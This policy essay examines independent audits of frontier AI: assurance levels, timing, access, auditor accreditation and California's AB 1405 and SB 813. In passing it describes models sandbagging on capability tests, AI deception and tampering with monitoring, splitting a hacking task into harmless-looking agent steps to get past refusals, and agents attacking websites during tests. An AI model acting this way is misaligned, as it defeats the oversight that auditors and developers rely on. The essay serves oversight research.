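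Components that are safe on their own may also form an unsafe system, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety and security. A model may refuse to plan a break-in to a company's network when a user asks for one outright. If the same model runs inside an agent, a system that works through long tasks by itself, a user can divide the break-in into harmless-looking jobs, such as listing the machines on the network, explaining an error message and writing a script that tries certain settings, and the model might accept each one. An auditor can also overestimate the risk by focusing on a model's raw abilities and overlooking strong controls around it.

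The last form, a boundary mismatch in security, arises when an auditor examines the wrong set of defenses. A company may protect its public service with careful logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave the servers that store its model weights much easier to enter. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of these protections. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

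A narrow audit can avoid all of these errors if the auditors state its scope, such as one chatbot in one configuration in March. Any reader who takes it for more is then mistaken. Stating the scope also costs far less than auditing a company. But customers and ministers tend to remember that a company "passed", and they can't tell from a report on one system what else the company is running. The wider audit is difficult because nobody has a standard way to combine findings about models, chips and managers into one conclusion. Brundage and colleagues say this still needs research.

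### When the audit happens

Before training, an auditor has no model to test but can examine things such as the security of the computers, the results from the previous model, the plan for tests during training and the conditions under which the company would stop. A finding can prevent a dangerous model from existing only at this stage. But new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, so even a good plan is weak evidence about what the finished model will do.

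Testing during training closes part of this gap, provided that somebody has decided what a bad result means. *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers stop whenever a frontier model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people or finding security holes in software. The pause letter, six months earlier, had called for every laboratory to stop on a given date.

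The scheme has five steps. Someone tests the model. If it fails, its developer stops training it, halts work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and holds back related research. Other developers hear of the failure and pause their similar work. During the pause, the original developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes only when certain safety thresholds are reached.

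Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, in which the pressure to pause comes from public opinion, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or the law. The shared auditor would test several companies' models and tell all the companies when a model failed. This would carry less antitrust risk than direct contact, since rivals who agree among themselves to stop work may be breaking competition law. An outside tester would also help because a developer has a strong reason to test its own models gently if a failure would halt its work and embarrass it before the whole industry.

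The proposal leaves its most important terms undefined. Alaga and Schuett do not say what counts as failing, which models are "similar" or which research is "related". The threshold has to be high enough that pauses are rare, because they are so disruptive, and low enough to catch every dangerous model. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which is easy to agree with because each expert can interpret "sufficiently" differently. The scheme also depends on being able to withdraw a model. Alaga and Schuett therefore ask participants not to publish the weights of frontier models, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

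The most popular time for an audit is before release, which is when the Future of Life Institute proposed it in its April 2023 brief. The auditor can then examine something close to the finished product, and the company is eager for the audit to end. Homewood and colleagues add that staff tend to behave better when they expect a reviewer, so tying the review to a release encourages good behaviour when it matters most. However, companies will resist the delay, and the auditor may feel rushed by a launch date.

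A release audit also comes too late for anything that happens inside the company before release. Some developers may not plan to release a model, and an audit triggered only by release might never reach them. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise selling products. Even testing can be dangerous. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that AI agents attacked business and government websites this year while developers were testing their ability to hack. To prevent that, an auditor would have had to inspect the test environment before the tests began. This is a strong reason to examine a model before its developer gives it any real work or an internet connection, although the auditor then has less evidence because nobody has used the model yet.

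Annual reviews suit things that change slowly, such as security practices, lines of responsibility and a company's willingness to hear bad news. A fixed date also stops the company from calling in reviewers only when it expects to do well. But staff can tidy up for the visit, and a company could train, release and replace a model between two visits.

An auditor has the best evidence after an incident, because the failure has left records. By then the harm has happened, but investigators in aviation and nuclear power also learn from near misses, which harm nobody. This only works if the company notices the near miss and reports it.

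Because an audit at any single point can miss something, Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would study governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they occur. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as a product's settings and behaviour, and alert the auditor to changes.

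### Access and the four assurance levels

Descriptions of access usually borrow three terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can put questions to a model and read the answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's intermediate reasoning, samples of internal logs, or the scores used to choose its next word. White-box access gives the auditor a full view, including the model's weights, design and training data.

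Auditors want deeper access because a model's answers can be misleading. A model that does badly on a hacking test may be unable to hack, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. These can look the same from outside, and examining the model's internals gives the auditor a better chance of telling them apart.

How far anyone can rely on a finding depends on more than access, since an auditor with full access but only two days to use it won't learn much. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine access with time and methods in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table summarizes the levels, each of which includes the access of those below it.

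| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Black-box, to several versions of a model, with the option of switching filters off | Grey-box, to the main systems, with samples of training and testing logs | White-box, to all models, with training data and detailed records of computing use | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure |
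| Access to the company | Organisation chart, signed statements, key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | Full access for several independent teams, with inspections at short notice |
| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attempts to break safeguards | Repeating some of the company's own tests; looking for sandbagging; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Automated monitoring; study of models' inner workings; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the monitoring itself |
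| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
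| Estimated cost | About $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor checks the company's statements against direct evidence, but assumes that the areas sampled are typical and that nobody is actively lying. At AAL-3, the auditor may look anywhere, and has to trust only that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is for people who expect the company to cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties, and think the United States and China might one day need it to check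 each other's compliance with shared safety standards.

At the upper levels, the hardest task is to confirm that nothing is missing from what the auditor sees. Someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and no test of the remaining models would reveal it. One remedy is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares what the company's chips could have done with what the company says they did. A large unexplained gap might mean a hidden training run. Rewards for whistleblowers serve the same purpose and require less technology.

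The access labels are imprecise. Brundage and colleagues' glossary classes a model's intermediate reasoning and word scores as grey-box access, but they call their AAL-1 auditor's access black-box even though it includes both. Anyone writing a contract or law would do better to list the items an auditor can see than to rely on these labels. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are also rough. The one for AAL-4 seems low for a regime with several independent teams, hardware testing and monitoring of every system that bears on risk.

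Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1, the lowest level, as the peak of current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. This would be a real change for most developers, since most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. Press reports played down how demanding AAL-1 is. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) called it similar to the outside evaluations that laboratories already used, and The Decoder said it roughly matched the current state.

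The period forecast for AAL-2 ended in mid-2026. The forecast was about when such audits would become possible, so the number completed would not settle whether it was right. It also had two conditions, investment in ways to protect companies' secrets and the standardisation of methods. Methods did not appear to be standardised by autumn 2026. Jefferson Public Radio reported that in September more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. California had asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set standards for what counts as an adequate audit. A willing company and a capable auditor could still agree on methods between themselves, so the forecast may have held for a few firms but not for the industry.

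AVERI might supply better evidence. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that the institute planned pilot audits, aiming to go "from 0 to 1" and leave most of the work to others.

The dates forecast for AAL-3 and AAL-4 have not yet arrived, and both forecasts assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Demand for closer scrutiny has grown. After this year's attacks by AI agents, the chief executives of leading companies committed to evaluations by independent auditors, and the Californian experts are also considering whether to require evaluators inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues list embedded auditors, with at least the access of an ordinary employee, as a low-technology way to monitor a company continuously. Such auditors would provide part of AAL-3, but the automated monitoring and compute accounting would still have to be developed through research.

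### Protecting what auditors see

Companies have good reasons to hesitate to give outsiders full access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents at public firms through third parties between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they write, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfigured system during a security compliance review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's stored data. If a frontier model's weights leaked this way, the audit would have caused the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

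The simplest way to protect sensitive material is to show the auditor less, but that weakens the findings. Other industries share such material under controls. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may study a rival's confidential figures if its members take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give them an advantage. An AI company could vet auditors much as it vets new staff, have them work on its premises and computers, log every file they open, and hold them liable for leaks. It could also divide the material so that no single auditor sees all of it, but abstraction errors arise when people see only parts, and somebody still has to put the whole together.

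Some newer methods would let an auditor test a model without being able to copy it. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tried one with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. The test ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a chip that protects both the model and the questions. By January 2026, developers had done this only with small systems not in commercial use.

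Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing anything else about it. A company might in principle prove that a model has a certain property while keeping its weights secret. These proofs still take too much computation for practical use at scale. They also cover only statements specified in advance, whereas auditors often need to follow up on unexpected findings.

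Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. A company that sees the questions could train its next model on them, and the scores would mean very little. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. Auditors can also put distinctive strings of text among the questions and later check whether a model has learned them. Secrecy matters in biology for another reason, since the answer key itself may be too dangerous to circulate.

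If a company still refuses to show something and can't justify the refusal, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and treat the refusal as a sign that the missing material is unfavourable. Without such a rule, a company could hide unfavourable material by calling it sensitive.

### When a finding should expire

A frontier system can change so often that an accurate audit report becomes misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should remain valid only while the facts it rests on are still true. It would name the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system, and define which changes are serious enough to make it lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor reviews the system again. A public website could show the current status of each company's audits. A simpler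 alternative is to have each certificate expire after a fixed period.

It is difficult to decide which changes to a model should cancel its certificate. Correcting a spelling mistake in the model's instructions shouldn't, and giving it control of a user's bank account should, but between these lie hundreds of changes whose effects nobody can predict without testing. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it counts, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. The same difficulty applies to the "substantial modification" that triggered a new assessment under the draft European rules. If too many changes cancel a certificate, a company might put off an urgent safety fix to avoid losing it.

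The auditor also has to find out when a system has changed. Researchers are developing ways to detect changes to a model's weights from its answers alone. Brundage and colleagues report little research on whether these methods would work for changes to instructions or filters, which are what cause configuration drift. To learn about those changes, an auditor must rely on the company to give notice or have monitoring software inside the company's systems. An AAL-1 auditor has neither the time nor the access for such monitoring, so a short expiry date is the safer choice.

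### The level that the letter's standard would need

An assurance level expresses how sure an auditor is of a finding, whether good or bad. An AAL-4 audit could establish that a company's safeguards are hopeless. Assurance levels therefore can't determine how much risk is acceptable. But the pause letter's "beyond a reasonable doubt" is mainly about how sure one must be, so it is fair to ask which level would meet that standard.

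AAL-1 would not, because the letter wanted outsiders to oversee development, and an AAL-1 auditor takes the company's account of that largely on trust.

A reasonable person still has reason to hesitate over an AAL-2 finding, because the auditor assumes that the company is not practising deception. Developers have a lot of money at stake in a release, and the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard show that audited companies sometimes lie. Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with "reasonable assurance", the term that financial auditors use for their higher grade of confidence, but it has little in common with "reasonable doubt" beyond the wording.

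Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-3 conclusion is "highly likely to be true". They give no probability, but this sounds close to the judges' average of about 90%. AAL-3 might be enough if that is the right threshold, but not if the ratio of harms is a million to one. Brundage and colleagues expect that a very sceptical party would refuse to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, which leaves only AAL-4.

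Even at AAL-4, an auditor who has ruled out deception knows only that the company did what it claims to have done. More access would not show whether that was enough to make the system safe. That is a scientific question, and the best methods for making AI behave as intended may have undiscovered weaknesses. For the most capable systems, the letter's standard would require both an audit at one of the two upper levels and better science than exists now.

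An audit carried out during a six-month pause in 2023 could have reached AAL-1 at best. A legislature that adopted the pause letter's standard today would have to either hold back the most capable systems until at least AAL-3 became feasible or let auditors certify them on evidence that cannot rule out deliberate deception.

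## Who is qualified to audit, and who decides

The Future of Life Institute asked for "independent outside experts" but did not specify what they should be experts in. Auditing even one safeguard can require several kinds of skill. Suppose a company claims that a filter stops its models from giving advice on biological weapons. Testing the filter requires someone who can attack it with the questions a capable biologist would ask, and who knows how to get the most out of a model. Checking that the filter was running in every product throughout the past year requires someone who can sample the company's records and notice which ones are missing. Neither a biologist nor an accountant would probably do both tasks well.

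Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues have written guidelines that add to the list of skills. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they think a proper evaluation needs experts in fields including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety. They also want audits to cover the incentives inside a company. Nobody has all of these skills, so it makes more sense to judge whether a team is qualified for a particular job than whether a person is qualified to audit AI.

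### The candidates

Evaluation non-profits such as METR and Transluce know the models best. Their researchers can bring out abilities that a model doesn't show at first, and they know what sandbagging looks like. But they have had less practice at reading board minutes or interviewing managers who may have something to hide. They also have no professional body that could discipline a bad evaluator.

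Accounting firms have nearly the opposite strengths. They do attestation, in which a licensed accountant examines someone else's claim and signs a conclusion about it. The profession has long had rules on how much evidence a conclusion needs and which records to keep, and a state board can take away the licence of an accountant who breaks them. Accountants already attest to things other than financial accounts, such as a technology company's security controls. A large firm could probably check today whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but it would have to hire other people to judge whether the framework is any good.

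Testing and certification companies, such as BSI or its American counterpart UL Solutions, can apply a written standard consistently thousands of times, and customers recognise their certification marks. But they need a standard to apply, and there is no agreed standard for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models.

Security testers try to break into a company's systems at its request. Their successes are unusually hard to dispute, because a tester who has copied a file from the server that holds the model weights has proved that a thief could do it. A failed attempt shows only that this team couldn't get in within the time available. Security testers also aren't trained to judge whether a model would help an amateur grow a pathogen.

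Academics have the least to lose by publishing bad news, but they usually work from outside the company. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) reports that independent evaluators lack legal protection and have no established channel for passing a flaw on to everyone it affects. Many therefore keep quiet, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are promises not to take action against researchers who test systems in good faith and follow established good practice. These would help academics find individual faults but would not give them access to a company's records, so they would still be poorly placed to audit the company as a whole.

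Government institutes can handle secret information and don't compete for fees. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network also expects third-party evaluators to do some of the work. In July 2026 it issued guidance on good practice for these evaluators, whom it called "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

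AI companies have the largest pool of expertise, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026) on the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. This gives them a good deal of influence over who counts as an expert. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes a process in which a company's internal teams assess a model's abilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders may confirm the results, apply independent methods or supply expertise the company lacks, "where appropriate". A company that follows this approach therefore decides where it needs outside help and which qualifications matter.

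### Standards proposed by evaluators

Some evaluators have begun to set their own terms. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced that a network of independent evaluation organisations would launch in San Diego and release a standard for independent evaluations at the event. The standard, AEF-1, sets minimum levels of access, independence and transparency for an outside evaluation. A small non-profit can cite it when a developer offers only two days with a model and wants a veto over the report.

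The more than 200 researchers and evaluators who signed the September 2026 letter raised similar concerns. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged advanced AI companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that companies admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the companies' own safety employees. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

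An evaluator could meet all of these conditions for honest work and still be incompetent. Admitting several groups helps a little, because a weak evaluator is easier to spot when a stronger one has tested the same model, but someone still has to decide which evaluator was right.

The emphasis is understandable because evaluators can see immediately when a company has denied them access or rewritten their conclusions, while competence is hard to define in a field whose methods change every few months. For example, an exam written in 2024 would have contained little about agents that attack the websites of uninvolved companies during a test. The people drafting standards also have reason to avoid a definition that would exclude some of their colleagues.

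Brundage and colleagues go further and propose a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program, with tiered certifications and endorsements for specialities. They think an organisation shouldn't need every skill to be accredited, since auditors can subcontract work or form a consortium. For example, a team of biologists might hold an endorsement for testing biological risks and have a partner assess the company's governance. Readers could then see from the accreditations which parts of a report each partner was competent to write.

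They would leave the accreditation programme to the evaluation field, but they also want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors". It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that the United States set up after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI body would also be a non-profit. Government would have the final say over its standards, and the body could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation.

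The argument for checking the auditors is that outsiders can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one. If a company goes three years without an accident, a careful auditor and a lazy one will have issued much the same reports. A catastrophe would show the difference too late, so somebody has to read the auditors' working papers beforehand. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers could start without legislation, by paying for published analysis of the quality of existing audits.

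Accreditation can also protect those who already have it from competition. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, all of which might want to be accredited, and a demanding entry test would keep out their future competitors. The co-authors are also among the few people who know what the test should contain. Final government approval of the standards is a partial safeguard if the government has somebody who can tell whether a requirement is necessary or just suits the organizations that proposed it.

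The European Union has not settled the matter either. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, the AI Office asked experts what independence and qualification requirements should apply to external evaluators working under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The office planned an online workshop for mid-July.

### California's register of auditors

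California has gone furthest in turning such ideas into law. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires auditors to register, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary grade above registration. California is the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq.

The registration law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applies to a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The definition extends well beyond frontier AI and could include an audit of a tool for screening job applicants. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of their compliance would presumably count. But the definition seems to leave out some of the most important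 work on frontier models. A research group that measured how well a model can hack, without examining any control that the law requires, would probably not need to register.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department. An earlier version of the bill would have imposed this requirement two years sooner. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom signed an executive order that moves some of the preparatory deadlines up to 2027.

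To register, an auditing firm has to pay an annual fee and give the agency its business details, a list of the California laws under which it audits, any certifications it holds and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It also has to file a standard operating procedure that names any standards it applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The firm may black out trade secrets in the procedure.

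Auditors would not have to pass an exam, show experience or hold a certification. The statute requires a firm to assign people who "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" for the audit, including any specialised expertise, but the firm itself judges whether they do. The agency may investigate if somebody complains, and it must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Registration is therefore a much weaker check than accreditation, although the agency has the power to add more demanding professional standards later.

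The word "collectively" is a sensible choice. It allows an accountant and a biologist to qualify together when neither would alone.

Firms must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". There may be several such standards for a hiring tool but almost none for a frontier model, in which case the duty requires little of firms.

AB 1405 is more specific about former employees. A firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the preceding 12 months, the auditee employed that person in a role with material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. Someone who ran a developer's biological tests until March could not audit those tests in June, but could audit the security of its data centres. A stricter earlier version barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

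The legislature also weakened the rule for auditors who go to work for the companies they audit. The earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after an audit before taking such a job. The final text only bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit. Brundage and colleagues wanted a waiting period for moves in both directions. The enacted rule does little to stop an auditor from going easy on a company in the hope of working there soon after the audit.

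There is a case for keeping these rules narrow. A one-year bar on former staff does little harm in financial auditing, because thousands of accountants have never worked for a given client. In frontier AI, a handful of companies employ many of the people who would know what to look for in an audit. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and launched AVERI 15 months later, so even the stricter version would have let him audit his old employer by then.

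After an audit, the firm must give the auditee a report that contains:

- the scope and objectives,
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis,
- for each deficiency, measures that would reasonably address it, if appropriate,
- whether the company has implemented and followed its internal safety standards, so far as they fall within the scope,
- the limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access,
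- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

The item on limitations is the most valuable, because it would expose many of the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues warn about. An auditor who never saw the internal version of a model would have to say so if that version was in scope. But the report goes to the auditee, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The item on internal standards covers compliance with those standards but not whether they are adequate, and the law does not require auditors to state a level of assurance. Firms must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators could at least reconstruct what an auditor knew.

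The law treats licensed accountants differently. If they follow their own profession's rules, it deems them to have met its requirements on the contents of reports and on independence, objectivity and competence. When the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must refer the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. These provisions spare accountants a second set of rules on matters they have handled for decades. Their code of conduct requires professional competence, so an accountant who took on a job involving model tests without the necessary help would break it. But the accountancy board would then have to decide what counts as competence in testing AI models.

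For everyone else, the main penalty is removal from the register, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency can also refer a case to the attorney general. Firms are forbidden to stop employees from reporting violations or to punish them for it. This matters because a junior employee may be the only person who knows that a test described in the report never took place.

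### The voluntary grade

SB 813 allows the Government Operations Agency to designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an AI auditor with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of an AI system and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use, along with whatever the agency needs to verify them. This is a form of accreditation, unlike registration, because the state judges competence before it grants the title.

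The legislature left most of the criteria to the agency. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must consider misrepresentation, poor documentation, failure to follow appropriate standards and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Including cybersecurity makes sense because an auditor with grey-box or white-box access is an attractive target for anyone who wants a developer's secrets.

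The agency will decide what "sufficient" means, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what a competent audit would involve, but they may favour requirements that suit their employers, which will be the companies being audited. Including competitors may help, since a rule that suits one company may not suit another, but all of them might prefer a lenient auditor. The agency has to report the groups' findings to the legislature, so any such preference may at least be visible.

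The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes an earlier version of the bill, in which a commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for auditors to apply. The advanced standard would have covered an AI system's safety, reliability, security and robustness, and its reasonably foreseeable risks. The enacted version drops both standards and no longer tries to specify what a system has to achieve. California will decide which organisations are qualified to be IVOs, but each IVO will use its own methods to judge safety. Two IVOs could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model and both remain in good standing. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, summarising its standards and methods, which should make such differences easier to notice.

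Developers can do business in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing any audit. The main inducement to be audited is that, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit "has been performed" to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court may consider the audit, but the company gets no immunity. According to Mondaq's guide, the exact meaning is unclear, and courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

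The clause refers to the performance of an audit but not its result, so a company could try to use an audit as evidence of care even if the auditor found serious faults. That would be risky, because the injured person's lawyers would ask to see the report and could use any known, uncorrected faults against the company. A cautious company might decide that it is safer not to commission an audit. The clause gives the most encouragement to developers who expect a good result, and they are probably not the ones who most need an audit.

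### Public or private auditors

California assumes that private organisations will do the auditing and the state will vet them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that public bodies should do some of the most sensitive auditing work themselves.

Stein and colleagues studied nine American auditing regimes in high-risk industries, adding a European comparison for online platforms. The cases range from the certification of airliners and medical software to company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. In each case, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. The researchers call this combination criticality. In aviation, where criticality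 is high, public bodies take a large part in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues derive a three-step rule for assigning audits from these cases. A government should first ask how critical an audit is, and give critical ones to public bodies or to auditors that a public body appoints. For less critical audits, it should ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them most cheaply. It can then match each part of the audit to a suitable auditor. For advanced AI, they want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially grey-box or white-box tests. Private firms, under public supervision, could run black-box tests and audit governance and security.

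The recommendation is plausible, but the case studies give it limited support. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe how regimes work without measuring their effectiveness. They assume that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the industry's conditions. Governments may have taken over the audits of dangerous industries because public auditors are better, or because voters demanded it after a disaster. Aviation is also a weaker example than it looks, because the US Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. It did so for the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months.

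Even without the case studies, there are good reasons for using public auditors for some tasks. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen may require classified knowledge. A public institute also doesn't depend on the developer for future business, and if it had legal powers, it could require access that a private auditor can only request.

The case for private auditors rests largely on speed and capacity. Brundage and colleagues want an ecosystem of for-profit and non-profit auditors partly so that society does not have to rely entirely on governments for the necessary "technical expertise, capacity, and agility". Private firms can usually hire faster than a ministry and pay closer to what a developer pays. The commentary in Fortune also argues that paying for independent verification would make it a field of its own, attracting engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers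 who now have little reason to leave the companies. Stein and colleagues agree that public bodies would need private support if there were many audits.

Private auditors also offer some protection against politics. A government may want its national AI companies to succeed, or may be a large customer of the company being audited. Its priorities can also change. The international network of government institutes dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name when it refocused on the science of measurement. Its members' work may be just as useful now, but a regime that relied on them alone would be subject to each new government's priorities.

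The division that Stein and colleagues propose seems right for individual tests, but it is harder to reconcile with the whole-company audit that Brundage and colleagues favour. If a public institute examines the model's internals while a private firm studies the company's governance, neither examines the whole company. Stein and colleagues would give a public institute some part in judging the evidence from every kind of audit, so it could combine the findings. To do that, the institute would need many people who understand governance as well as models.

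### How many auditors there are

Stein and colleagues estimate that in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, a public auditing body for advanced AI might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. They call this a rough first approximation and note that an industry's size is an imperfect guide to how many audits it needs.

Nobody knows how many people could audit frontier AI models today, because no register of auditors exists. California's register will give the first indication, although it will include auditors of hiring software as well as people who can test a frontier model.

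When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune (2026). The target works out at about $460,000 per person per year, including non-staff costs. Not all 14 would be auditing companies, because AVERI mainly develops standards and runs pilots.

The shortage of experienced auditors is a bigger obstacle than money. At Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $1 million or more each, AAL-2 audits of the twelve companies that had safety frameworks in May 2025 would cost at least $12 million, slightly less than AVERI's two-year target. Companies that train frontier models can easily afford that, but they could not hire twelve experienced teams at the same time, because hardly anyone has done an AAL-2 audit.

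Regulation could worsen the shortage of auditors before easing it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that the Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of the registration scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees covered the full estimated cost and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it could deter a non-profit with five employees. The agency could avoid this by charging small organisations less or by using general tax revenue.

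Demand for independent audits is growing. Jefferson Public Radio reported that nearly 30 countries support an international statement calling for independent AI evaluations. If governments set a high bar for auditors now, the few organisations that qualify will have more work than they can do well, but a low bar will admit many auditors with unreliable conclusions.

Pairing accounting firms with evaluation groups would ease the shortage faster than training people to do both jobs. Accountants could handle sampling, records and most interviews, which make up much of an audit. The scarce evaluators could then spend their time evaluating the model and judging whether the company's safeguards would work. California's rule on collective competence already permits such teams. The firm and the evaluation group would have to agree in advance who signs the conclusion, because an accountant should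 not vouch for a biological test they don't understand.

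## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations assessing frontier AI rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. The pause letter asked for independent experts, but whether an expert can be independent of a company that pays them depends largely on what the company can do if the expert displeases it.

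### How a flat fee can still buy a kind report

Brundage and colleagues treat a fixed annual fee, paid whatever the auditor finds, as a minimum, but they don't think it is enough. Suppose an audit firm on such a fee makes a profit of $200,000 on each audit and hopes to keep the client for another five years, so that the relationship is worth $1 million. If an honest but unfavorable report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, it costs the firm $500,000 in expected profit, two and a half times its profit on one audit. A lenient report is risky too, because somebody may later discover what the auditor overlooked. But it is still the more profitable choice if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the loss that would follow, is less than $500,000.

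Few auditors would make this calculation, but they may be biased without it. Psychological research by Max Bazerman and others suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, however hard they try. An evaluator who has spent three months among a developer's staff will probably give them the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result.

Evaluators who take no fee still depend on developers to grant them access voluntarily, and a company may refuse to share its next model with an evaluator who has embarrassed it. Brundage and colleagues think this could lead evaluators to soften their conclusions, especially as public reports of safety problems can cause a backlash in the press. The threat is worse in a small field, because a research group that loses access to one of five leading developers loses a fifth of what it studies, while an accountant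 who loses a client can look for another.

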